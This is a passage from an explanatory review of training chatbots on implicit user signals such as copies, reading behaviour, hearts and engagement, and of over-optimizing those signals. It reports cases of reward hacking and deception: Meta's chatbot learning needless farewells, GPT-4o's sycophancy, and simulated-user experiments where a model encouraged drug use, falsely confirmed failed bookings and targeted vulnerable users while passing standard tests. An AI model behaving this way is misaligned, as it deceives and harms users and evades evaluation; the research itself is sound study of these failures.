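Wang and colleagues also used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two chatbots with reinforcement learning. After training with ImplicitRM, 88% of the larger chatbot's replies to harmful requests from the WildGuardMix benchmark were safe, compared with 77% for the simplest baseline and 84% for the best competing method. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the replies and was instructed to count refusals as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 100%.

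In this test, the simulated user likes and copies the safer replies because the labels record severity of harm. A real person who asks for malware would be more likely to copy the code than the refusal. Real copies, like the praise in Liu and colleagues' data, could therefore teach a chatbot to comply with harmful requests.

### Is the reward model unbiased?

Wang and colleagues prove that their training loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would calculate from users' true preferences. The proof assumes that the estimated group probabilities are correct. This condition is very hard to meet, because calculating those probabilities requires the preferences and propensities that the method is trying to learn. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (2023) states the same limit for a related method, whose loss is unbiased under selection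 bias only if the guessed preference probabilities are true.

The correct values can't be inferred from copies alone. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, point out that the data show only the product of the two factors, and call separating them "clearly impossible in general". The table gives three explanations for the copy rates of 8% and 72% in the earlier example.

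| Explanation | Small talk liked | Liked small talk copied | Facts liked | Liked facts copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users like both equally | 80% | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| The factors are swapped | 10% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Users copy everything they like | 8% | 100% | 72% | 100% |

Each row predicts the same copies, so a larger log wouldn't help a developer choose between them. Bekker and Davis warn about the last row in particular, because a propensity of 1 for every case fits the data perfectly but isn't the desired answer.

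Assumptions about the shape of the two factors can narrow the possibilities. Furmańczyk and colleagues prove that if both are logistic functions, in which a weighted sum of features passes through the sigmoid function, the observed rates determine the two functions but not which is the preference and which is the propensity. To tell them apart, the researchers have to assume that one set of weights is larger in total than the other.

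ImplicitRM has the same symmetry. Its two networks have the same design and input, and swapping their outputs leaves the equations unchanged. If they started out identical, they would be trained identically and both move towards the square root of the copy rate, which is 28% for small talk and 85% for facts. Those scores would still misrepresent what users like, though they could have a higher R² than the raw copy rates because taking the square root raises scores that are too low. In practice, networks start with different random values, but the copies don't determine which one learns preference.

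The frozen language model may explain some of ImplicitRM's performance. Wang and colleagues' default choice, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, is already a reward model, so its internal numbers probably reflect explicit preference labels from people or other models. This can't be the whole explanation, because ImplicitRM also beat the simplest baseline on PKU-SafeRLHF when it used five general language models instead, reaching an R² between 0.69 and 0.81.

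#### Information that could separate the factors

Bekker and Davis suggest assuming that propensity depends on only a few known features. For a chatbot, these might be the type of request and whether the user is on a phone. They also look for cases that are certain to be positive, such as a web page with a "buy" button when the task is to find commercial pages. If a developer could identify small talk that users certainly liked, its copy rate would equal the propensity for small talk. But conversations rarely contain such clear evidence.

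*Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* instead uses separate data about exposure. For a chatbot, such data might include whether the last paragraph of a reply appeared on the screen.

The developer could interpret the implicit signal more directly by collecting explicit ratings, asking a random sample of users who copied nothing whether they liked the reply. If the first row of the table is right, 78% would say yes for small talk and 29% for facts. Under the swapped explanation, the figures would be 2% and 64%, and if users copy everything they like, nobody would say yes. A few hundred answers could settle the question if the people who respond resemble those who don't.

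Even a correct separation would measure preference only if a copy always means approval. Wang and colleagues assume this, though they mention misclicks as an exception. People may also copy a doubtful claim to check it, or copy code and discover later that it doesn't run. ImplicitRM counts each of these copies fully as a liked reply, and a better estimate of propensity can't correct that.

### What people read

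A user who copies nothing still moves the mouse and looks at the screen. *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results Pages* (Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva, 2025) notes that researchers have treated mouse movement as a fairly reasonable proxy for gaze on search pages. Chang and colleagues recorded both mouse and eye movements while people read chatbot replies, to find out whether these movements reveal which reply a person prefers.

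Their dataset contains 1,336 exchanges with 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker chose a topic and asked at least three questions about it. In 695 exchanges, the worker saw replies from two language models side by side and said which was better. In the other 641, they saw one reply and compared it with the previous reply. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and an estimate of where the worker was looking, which the program WebGazer calculated from webcam images.

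On average, workers paid most attention to the early part of a reply. They quickly reached the end of short replies and then went back over them, but they moved through long replies more slowly and spent more time near the beginning. They also read the left reply faster than the right one. But individuals varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and returned to earlier text, and some barely read the reply.

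The dataset probably understates how often people skim. Chang and colleagues checked workers who had looked at too little of the text and removed 24 of them, partly because they had summarized the conversation poorly. The remaining workers also knew they would have to rate the replies, which gave them more reason than ordinary users to read to the end. When an ordinary user doesn't complain about the last paragraph of a long reply, it may be only because they didn't read that far.

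The mouse followed the gaze closely for medium and long replies, where workers had to move it into the text box to scroll, but only weakly for short ones. The study's instructions may have strengthened this link by encouraging workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking, which people don't normally do. WebGazer may also have inferred gaze partly from mouse use, since its gaze model calibrates itself using visitors' interactions with a page.

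### Predicting preferences from mouse and gaze

Chang and colleagues trained models to predict which of the two replies a worker preferred. The main model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs included how long the worker spent on each reply, how far they read and how long the replies were. The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the language models' replies from before and after this training from 1 to 10.

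| Source of the preference labels | Accuracy on 695 comparisons | Average gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, with a small language model | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Random forest, all features | 60.7% | not tested |
| Random forest, selected features without the mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Random forest, selected features without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Random forest, all selected features | 64.2% | 0.19 |
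| The workers' own answers | not applicable | 0.11 |

The text-only accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Chang and colleagues explain that modern chatbots rarely make errors that are obvious to someone unfamiliar with the topic. Two much larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma-4 31B, did no better with the text alone. Reading behaviour therefore seems to contain information that the text lacks, most plausibly because people spend longer on a reply they like and read further into it.

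#### How much of the gain is real?

The rise from 55% to 64% probably overstates the improvement, because Chang and colleagues selected features using all the data. They trained a random forest on every comparison and kept the 50 features it relied on most. They then divided the comparisons into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth. The test comparisons had already influenced the choice of features, and with only 695 comparisons, some features could have been selected by chance.

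The random forest that used all the features avoids this problem and was 60.7% accurate. The evidence best supports a gain of about five percentage points. The gain could be up to 3.5 points larger if feature selection removed useless features rather than fitting chance patterns. Selecting features separately within each training set would resolve this uncertainty.

Part of the remaining gain could come from the type of model. The text-only figure comes from a language model, and Chang and colleagues do not report results for a random forest that uses only text features such as length. When they gave the same small language model the mouse and gaze features as well, its accuracy rose only from 55.5% to 59.0%.

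The rating itself may also leak into the data, because recording continued while workers answered the questions below the replies. If a worker looked again at the winning reply or moved the mouse across it while marking it, the trace would partly record the answer that the model was supposed to predict. Chang and colleagues recognized this and calculated some features only from reading time, excluding periods when they estimated that the worker was rating or typing. But other features cover the whole recording. A stricter test would discard everything after the worker first moved towards the rating questions.

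The workers' behaviour may also be hard to reproduce outside a side-by-side comparison, and most chatbots show one reply at a time. When Chang and colleagues tried to predict a worker's score for a single reply on a five-point scale, R² was only about 0.05. They did better at predicting whether the worker preferred the current reply to the previous one, with 63% accuracy compared with 52% for text alone, but this test had only 248 comparisons.

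#### From better predictions to better replies

The model without gaze features, which was 62.7% accurate, increased the DPO gain from 0.12 to 0.35. The model with both signals had the highest accuracy, 64%, but produced a gain of only 0.19. Chang and colleagues suspect that the language models overfitted to noise in the gaze data, especially for long replies.

Training on the workers' own answers produced a gain of only 0.11, even though the random forests had learned from those same answers. But the training methods differed, so the results don't show that mouse movement reveals preferences better than asking does. The random forests gave each prediction a confidence level, which let the variant of DPO give more weight to the clear cases. The workers' answers had no confidence levels, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for them.

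All these gains are small on a scale from 1 to 10, with a standard error of about 0.05. In a test of 30 requests with one of the language models, two people rated each reply. Their overall scores were 0.38 points higher after training with both signals, but the test didn't include the version without gaze features that had done best with GPT-4.1 mini.

This reward model needs a record of someone reading the reply, so unlike Diamante's scorer, it can't score a reply that nobody has seen. A developer could use it to label logged comparisons for DPO, but not to rerank 20 new candidates before the chatbot answers.

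### Consent to recording

Chang and colleagues obtained approval from their university's ethics board. New workers first read a consent page that mentioned the webcam, and the browser separately asked for camera access. The researchers stored positions on the screen but no video, and they anonymized worker IDs before releasing the data. They warn that their findings could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without users' consent.

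The warning applies especially to mouse tracking, because a browser asks for permission before a website can use the camera but not before a page reads the pointer's position. Users learn that a chatbot is recording their mouse movements only if the developer tells them. Processing camera images on the user's own computer can limit what the developer receives, and Brown University's tool runs entirely in the visitor's browser. But even without images, a record of which sentences someone reread, perhaps about an illness or a debt, can be sensitive.

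The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to such records when they relate to an identifiable person, as they normally do when stored with a user account. If the developer relies on consent, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. Replacing names with codes doesn't remove these duties if the developer can still link the codes to people. Consent to a paid study of reading wouldn't cover an unrelated commercial use of the same records.

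Asking for consent also changes the data. People who refuse leave no record of their behavior, and they may read or react differently from those who agree. Their silence is also hard to interpret, so a developer who respects their choice can learn their preferences only by asking in some other way.

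## What happens when a chatbot is trained to maximize these signals?

An implicit preference signal can rate most replies correctly and still be a bad target for training. A few errors do little harm when a developer only uses the signal to evaluate an existing chatbot, but training makes high-scoring replies more common, including those that score well by mistake. Over-optimization means training so hard on an imperfect signal that the score keeps rising while what it is meant to measure gets worse.

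### How reranking magnifies a small error

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on the hearts that users attach to replies. For 95% of the chatbot's replies, the model's score equals the reply's value to the user, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 points. The other 5% are affectionate farewells, which score 12 because people often send a heart as they leave. They are worth only 2 points, because the owner of the sick cat wanted advice.

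The developer then uses this reward model for reranking. The table shows what happens as the number of candidates grows.

| Candidates | Chance of returning a farewell | Average score | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 19% | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 64% | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 99% | 12.0 | 2.0 |

Reranking four candidates helps users because the best ordinary reply usually scores highest. With 20 candidates, users are slightly worse off than if the chatbot had returned its first attempt. The average score has doubled, however, so a developer who looked only at the score would think the chatbot was steadily improving.

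Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for this effect. If N is the number of candidates, then

increase in the share of faulty replies = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here g is 1 for a reply with the fault and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of the chatbot's replies that score no higher than this one. The covariance is positive if faulty replies tend to have larger values of U^(N−1), which acts as a weight. With four candidates, a reply in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.125, and one that beats 99% of the others has a weight of 0.97. With 20 candidates, the weights are 0.000002 and 0.83. The more candidates there are, the more the result depends on the few replies at the top of the ranking, which in the example are the farewells.

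Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Under the objective it shares with DPO, a reply with reward r gets a weight of e^(r/k), so lowering the drift penalty k is like adding candidates. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak training, a fault spreads if faulty replies score higher on average. Under strong training, rare replies with extreme scores can outweigh the average. A fault that becomes rarer in a trial with weak training can therefore still spread in the full training run.

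They tested the theory on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They took factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer or challenged a right one, collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Reranking a larger number of candidate replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

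Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when the same person asks the question and judges the answer, because someone with a false belief will tend to favour replies that agree with it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, signals from ordinary users are especially prone to this bias, since the person who reacts to a reply is almost always the one who asked for it.

### Which answers BlenderBot's users gave

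An early experiment compared several implicit signals as training targets for the same chatbot. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used public logs from BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had put online. The logs contain 3.1 million chatbot messages from August 2022 to January 2023, and about as many from users. They labelled each chatbot message as good or bad according to what the user did next. Depending on the version of the experiment, a message was good if the user replied at all, if the reply was long, or if it sounded happy.

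For each version, a classifier learned to predict the label and then reranked 20 candidate replies from BlenderBot. The three versions based on mood also required an answer of at least five words. Five crowdworkers compared each reply with one from the original BlenderBot, and GPT-3.5 checked the replies for unwanted qualities. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

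| A message counts as good if the user's answer | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| exists | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| has at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| is not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| is positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
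| is joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Crowdworkers judged the chatbot's replies best when it aimed for long answers from the user. These replies won 43% of comparisons and lost 31%. Aiming for any answer at all did not improve the replies, even though the average score from the classifier rose from 0.957 to 0.999. It also produced the most controversial replies, which Pang and colleagues suggest may provoke the user into responding again. Aiming for joy halved the share of controversial replies, though the researchers point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

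Training on nearly every target made the chatbot ask more questions, probably because a question is an easy way to get a reply. With some targets, the questions were also off-topic more often.

Some of these effects are better supported than others. Each percentage comes from 200 replies, so the rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% means 49 replies instead of 34, which could be partly chance. The fall from 34 replies to 17 under the joy signal is less likely to be chance. The leads for long and joyful answers are probably a little too high, because the researchers judged 100 pairs for each target and added another 100 only where the early results looked promising. Reranking replies by their probability under BlenderBot, with no user signal, gave a lead of 3 points. In a direct comparison, the long-answer version beat this method by 37% to 29.5%.

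### Engagement on a live platform

Pang and colleagues had crowdworkers judge single replies, so they couldn't observe whether users came back. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) measured this on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature because conversational data made it bland. A reward model then picked the best of four replies.

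The two implicit signals the researchers tried were whether the conversation continued and whether the user pressed a button to regenerate the reply. They gave each group of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models or with none, and followed the users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| The reward model predicts that | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
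|---|---|---|
| the conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| the user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations the most increased retention by 12.1%, about half the 24.7% increase from the other signal. A developer who measured only conversation length would have picked the wrong signal, even for the commercial goal of keeping users. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the difference is fairly clear.

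Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo showed a similar pattern. According to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), the 10% of users with the longest sessions later had fewer sessions than average. This is only a correlation, and people with unusually long sessions may differ from other users. Chai's comparison of randomized groups is better evidence that a developer can lengthen conversations without an equal gain in loyalty.

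Irvine and colleagues also varied the number of candidates. Compared with choosing from four replies, choosing from eight lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and choosing from 16 lengthened them by 13.6%. Conversation length didn't peak, but over-optimization could still have occurred, because conversation length is close to the signal that the reward model had learned to predict. The score also keeps rising in the farewell example. To find a peak, the researchers would have needed an independent measure of whether the longer conversations were better.

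Explicit ratings gave smaller gains. Users had given 84% of rated messages the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a message would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted four stars had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that avoiding poor replies matters more than seeking top ratings.

Chai's paper treats engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot. It doesn't examine whether the replies became more controversial or whether the extra time users spent was good for them. It is also a rough preprint, with an X still in place of some figures.

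### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues went further than reranking and trained a chatbot on a user signal, the heart emoji. Users give a heart to only about one in 1,000 messages from Meta's chatbot. To give the reward model enough examples, they built a training set of a million messages, 10% of which had hearts.

Han and colleagues first tested whether the reward model could predict how many hearts a new chatbot would attract. For ten versions of the chatbot, they compared the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95, so the reward model looks very useful for screening new releases. But the researchers hadn't trained any of the ten versions directly to attract hearts. A reward model that overrates farewells would also look reliable on chatbots that rarely say goodbye, and the error would matter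 only once training on its scores made farewells more common.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a weight of 0.7 for the helpfulness reward and 0.3 for the safety reward, and only the weight on hearts differed.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Wrongful refusals | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
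| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The statistical evidence for this increase is strong, but the margin of error for the smaller increase ranges from below 1% to almost 19%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats each message as independent even though one user can give many hearts.

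Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes its zero point arbitrary. By that formula, a difference of 0.07 means the baseline's reply would win about 52% of comparisons, and a difference of 0.25 means about 56%. The loss is therefore slight at the lower weight and noticeable at the higher one.

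#### What the chatbot learned

The most visible change was in tone, as replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, which had already received most of the hearts. Han and colleagues break down the results by type of use but not by type of user, so it is unclear whether lonely people, for instance, reacted differently. They also found the reward model poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and regard it as useful mainly for improving tone.

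The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. A farewell makes users more likely to react, whatever they thought of the advice. At the higher weight, the chatbot overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending love!" and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The researchers saw no such repetition at the lower weight, but in one sample reply from that version, the chatbot answers a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day and ending the conversation.

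Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, while BlenderBot asked more questions when it was trained to get an answer from the user. Because questions encourage users to send another message and farewells encourage them to give a heart, each chatbot learned the behavior its signal rewarded. Developers therefore can't tell from either change how many questions people want.

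The reward model had correctly predicted that the new chatbots would receive more hearts. But hearts had become a worse guide to how useful the replies were, so predicting hearts more accurately would not have solved the problem.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Explicit ratings can have the same fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

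OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The resulting model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

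OpenAI's checks before release failed partly because none of them tested specifically for sycophancy. The model did well in a small trial with users, which measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. But these measures were similar to the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty would be expected to do well on them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

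The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about cause than Meta's experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison with and without the thumbs reward. It is better evidence that positive user feedback can lead a developer to overrule people who have noticed a problem.

OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before release and treat personality and honesty problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics are good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase for interested users and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

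### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Users can see a farewell or a compliment, but more harmful behaviour can also earn good feedback if the user is vulnerable or can't see what the chatbot has done. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies this with users simulated by language models. The researchers started from a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the simulated users rated the model's replies, and the researchers used KTO to train it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The simulated users then rated the new version in the next round.

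The researchers designed four situations in which harmful replies would earn better ratings:

- A user tells a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewards encouragement.
- A user wants to book a flight, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful, and rates the chatbot higher if they go ahead and have a good experience.
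- A user reveals a political opinion and rewards agreement.

The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds. As a therapist, it encouraged drug use and violence. It told travellers that the failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, showed the same tendency.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other 98% were independent and rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original chatbot on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the test questions contained no sign of a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues recommend also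 inspecting the chatbot's replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, but outside testers usually can't do this.

These experiments show what a chatbot can learn from bad feedback, but not how often real people give it. The researchers wrote the rules that made the simulated users reward harm, and they concede that the scenario involving advice on harmful actions is unrealistic. They argue that the results matter even if only a small minority of users behave this way.

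#### Do real users reward such replies?

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to look for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. A conversation has this potential if it could distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Conversations with this potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

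About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The most common mechanism was the chatbot agreeing with what the user already believed, sometimes including delusions of persecution. The classification is approximate. The paper reports that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Relationship support was also among the uses where Meta's training raised hearts the most. The two studies concern different chatbots, and Han and colleagues don't report that anyone came to harm. But a developer who trains on user approval would be wise to look at these conversations first.

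### Defences against over-optimization

#### Several rewards at once

A second reward can help if it doesn't share the first one's errors. In the farewell example, suppose the developer adds an accurate helpfulness score to the heart score. A farewell now gets 12 + 2 = 14 points, while an ordinary reply worth 8 gets 8 + 8 = 16. With 20 candidates, the chance of returning a farewell drops from 64% to about 0.1%. If the helpfulness score also favoured affectionate farewells, adding it would help much less.

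Meta's results are less encouraging than the example. Farewells became more common at each weight on hearts, even though helpfulness and safety were also rewarded at fixed weights. One reason may be that Han and colleagues applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so nothing penalized an unhelpful goodbye on the prompts for hearts. By trying several weights, they found a version without obvious repetition, but that version lost much of the gain in hearts.

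They suggest instead that a reply earn credit for a likely heart only if its helpfulness score is high. LaMDA used a similar rule, discarding unsafe replies before ranking the rest. Nobody has reported a test of this rule with hearts. Pang and colleagues found that the long-answer version's lead over the original BlenderBot grew from 12 to 16 points when they left out its controversial, unfriendly, insincere and off-topic replies. This suggests that a filter could help, although in practice the chatbot would have to replace each reply it removed.

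Williams and colleagues found that adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, although it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and still steered people away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

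#### Limits on drift

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model limits the damage from a faulty reward, but it restrains good changes as well as bad ones. In the farewell example, the original chatbot says goodbye in 5% of its replies. With reinforcement learning in place of reranking, that rises to 15% when the penalty strength k is 5, 42% when k is 2 and 80% when k is 1. The average value to the user is 5.9 at k = 5 and 3.4 at k = 1, so a strong penalty works better than a weak one. Han and colleagues also used such a penalty, and their chatbot still learned to say goodbye.

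Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective remedy for sycophancy, subtracting a fixed number of points from replies that agree with a false belief. They calculate the smallest deduction that keeps such replies from becoming more common than in the original model. It equals k log(A/B), where A is the average of e^(r/k) over the agreeing replies and B is its average over the others. For farewells at k = 2, the deduction would be 5.2 points. Farewells would return to 5% of replies, and the average value to the user would rise from 5.5 to 7.8, because the chatbot could still learn from the reward in every other respect.

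Recognizing the fault is difficult because a developer has to know what to look for and needs a detector that still works when a chatbot is trained against it. Chatbots often imply agreement without stating it, and one could learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar deduction reduced sycophancy when used to rerank responses, but they haven't trained a chatbot with their own version.

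#### Signals tied to later satisfaction

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A delayed signal can reflect problems that users discover later, as when a traveller rewards a booking confirmation and learns at the airport that it was false. But it is hard to learn from, because whether a person returns a month later depends on hundreds of replies and many other things. Han and colleagues warn that retention is difficult to model. Pang and colleagues had a milder form of the problem when they couldn't train a useful classifier to predict how many more messages a user would send.

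Developers can instead use a later outcome to choose among quick signals, as Irvine and colleagues did when they compared reward models by the share of users still active on day 30. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly for their link to retention. Among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. However, these figures compare different people, and cheerful people may both give more hearts and return more often. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the chatbots trained on hearts, so it is unknown whether the extra hearts led more users to return.

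Users may also return to a chatbot without being satisfied. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who consulted Claude compulsively and felt distress at the thought of losing access, and a reward for retention would count them as successes. Asking users later how they feel would catch some harms. Several dozen users in the study sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written, and many soon regretted it. But most users who acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had confirmed still held those beliefs and expressed no regret, so a later survey would probably record them as satisfied.

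#### Fresh feedback after each release

Pang and colleagues suggest releasing the improved chatbot, collecting new reactions and training again. The new data can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts how people will react to a new kind of reply. For instance, if the improved chatbot asks too many questions, users may stop answering them, and the next reward model can learn this.

Collecting new ratings during training can't correct errors in the users' reactions. Williams and colleagues collected new ratings from their simulated users in every round, and the harmful behaviour still grew more extreme as training went on. Simulated travellers who couldn't see that the booking had failed kept rewarding the chatbot for telling them it had succeeded.
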